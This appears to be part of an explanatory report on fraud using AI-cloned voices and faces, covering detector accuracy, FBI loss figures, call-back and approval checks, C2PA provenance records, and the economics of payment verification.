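Detection software does well on the kinds of fakes it was trained on and much worse on others. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra and colleagues tested open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. The detectors scored 45% to 50% lower than on older test sets, depending on whether they were judging images, sound or video. New generators were only part of the reason, since clips online also contain background noise and lose quality as people share them. Commercial detectors and detectors retrained on the new material did better, but they were still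 less accurate than human forensic analysts. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports that people and software share some weaknesses, so using both may help less than hoped.

Even a good detector would raise many false alarms, because most calls are genuine. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 calls, 20 of them fake, and its detector catches 90% of the fakes but also flags 2% of the genuine calls. It would catch 18 fakes and wrongly flag about 2,000 genuine calls. The bank could use the detector to choose which calls to check further, but it could not hang up on everyone flagged.

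### How much of the money is lost to AI

People reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2025, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The FBI labelled $893 million of this, about 4%, as related to AI. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) gives the AI-related part of losses from several kinds of fraud. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment.

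| Type of fraud | Total reported loss | Loss labelled as AI-related | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | Over $30 million | 1% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
| Employment | $363 million | About $13 million | 4% |

The label covers any use of AI, including chatbots that write messages to victims, so cloned voices and faces account for only part of the $893 million. Calls in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble led to just over $5 million in reported losses.

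The figures probably miss many cases, because a case is labeled AI-related only if the victim notices the AI. The three men are accused of taking $129 million over 20 months, an average of about $77 million a year. That is more than twice the AI-related total for business email compromise in 2025, although some of their victims were outside the United States and may not have reported to the FBI.

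Some victims may also wrongly blame AI for an ordinary scam, because people often mistake real voices for artificial ones. Even when a criminal did use AI, he might have got the money without it. The fake lawyer's script would have worked in any good actor's voice. The FBI's figures therefore cannot show how much less people would have lost without voice cloning.

### Checking who is calling

With a call-back, the employee doesn't have to judge whether the voice is real. They hang up and dial a number from the company's own records, not one given in the suspicious email or call. This should reach the real chief executive however good the clone was.

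Calling back a known number can fail, but it forces a criminal who has cloned a voice to commit a second, less common fraud. Although SecureWorld warns that call-backs are no longer reliable now that criminals can clone voices, a clone alone does not let a criminal answer someone else's phone. He would also have to take over the number, for example by persuading a phone company to move it to his own SIM card. The FBI received 971 complaints about this kind of fraud in 2025, compared with 24,768 about business email compromise.

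A second approver helps only if that person checks independently. If a fifth of employees would believe the calls, a fraud that had to fool two employees separately would succeed 4% of the time. But if the first tells the second that the chief executive has personally approved the deal, the second may sign without checking. Brinsa adds that an employee who holds up a payment should be able to count on the company's support, even if the caller really was the boss.

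These checks are harder for individuals. A grandmother who hears her grandson begging for bail money has no staff to verify the request. If she rings him at two in the morning, he may be asleep, and the caller may have told her that his phone is broken. She could ring his parents or ask for a password the family had agreed in advance, but she would have to remember to do so while frightened. A company can usually delay a payment until the next day without much harm, whereas she may believe that any delay will hurt her grandson. Older adults suffered $352 million of the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people.

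### Signed records of origin

Nobody can recall a video once it is on social media, but its maker can attach a record of where it came from. The main standard for this is C2PA, developed since 2021 by a group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or editing program that supports it records how the file was made, stores a hash of the contents, and adds a digital signature. If someone changes the picture without updating the record, the hash no longer matches, so the viewer doesn't have to look for odd shadows or strange lips to detect the change.

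The record does not prove that the scene was real, because a camera can sign a photograph of a screen. The signing system can also have flaws. In 2025 a photographer found that a Nikon camera would sign an image from a different camera, and Nikon cancelled the certificates it had issued.

Most files have no record, which is a larger problem. Google's Pixel 10 phone has added one to every photo since 2025, but many other cameras add none, and websites often remove the record when they compress an upload. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, in a description they had to open. As long as most genuine recordings also lack a record, a missing record is weak evidence that a video is fake.

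This makes it easier to dismiss a true recording. In September 2025 President Trump said that a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window was probably AI-generated, although his press team had already indicated it was real. In experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested how well such denials work. Politicians gained support by falsely calling a written report of a scandal misinformation, but the tactic mostly failed when there was video. The experiments ended in 2022, before convincing AI video was widely available, so the tactic may work better now. If an honest witness's camera had signed the original recording, that would help the witness answer a denial.

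### Why one victim's warning protects few others

A fraudster soon learns whether a scam has worked by whether the money arrives. He can also test a cloned voice against detection software in private. But he can't practise privately on the accounts clerk he plans to deceive, as a hacker can on a copy of Firefox, and after each failed call the person he called can report the attempt.

The witness's warning may not help other targets much. The alleged fraud ran from July 2024 to February 2026 and targeted thousands of companies, according to two ABC News reports, *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) and *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). The New York bank's escape in October did not protect the one in Rhode Island. A software patch blocks an exploit wherever people install it, but a warning about a fake lawyer does little to help someone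 spot a fake auditor. Banks can protect each other more directly by sharing the numbers of accounts that received stolen money, though criminals can open new ones.

Because warnings spread so poorly, the group could fail nearly every time and still make money. ABC News lists the losses of six victims, which total $32 million, an average of about $5.3 million. If the other victims lost similar amounts, only about 24 companies paid, perhaps one in every hundred approached. The number would be higher if prosecutors listed the largest losses.

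A fraudster needs to fool only one employee, but a company can defend itself without making every employee immune, because all the calls lead to a payment. A strict check on payments protects against a fake chief executive, a fake lawyer and whatever role fraudsters invent next. A company can introduce this rule in a day without waiting for a supplier to write a patch, though each company has to do this for itself.

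The company also has good reason to pay for the check, because it would bear the loss. If it sends money to 500 new accounts a year and each check takes 15 minutes, the checks take 125 hours a year and cost $5,000 at $40 an hour. That is worth paying if the company would otherwise face even a one in 1,000 chance each year of losing $5 million.

When fraud targets private individuals, the bank or phone company is often better placed to stop it than the customer, but has less reason to because the customer loses the money. Britain has changed this for many domestic bank transfers. Since October 2024, banks there have had to refund most people tricked into making one, up to £85,000. The sender's and recipient's banks split the cost, so the bank that gave the criminal an account now has a financial reason to find out who he is.
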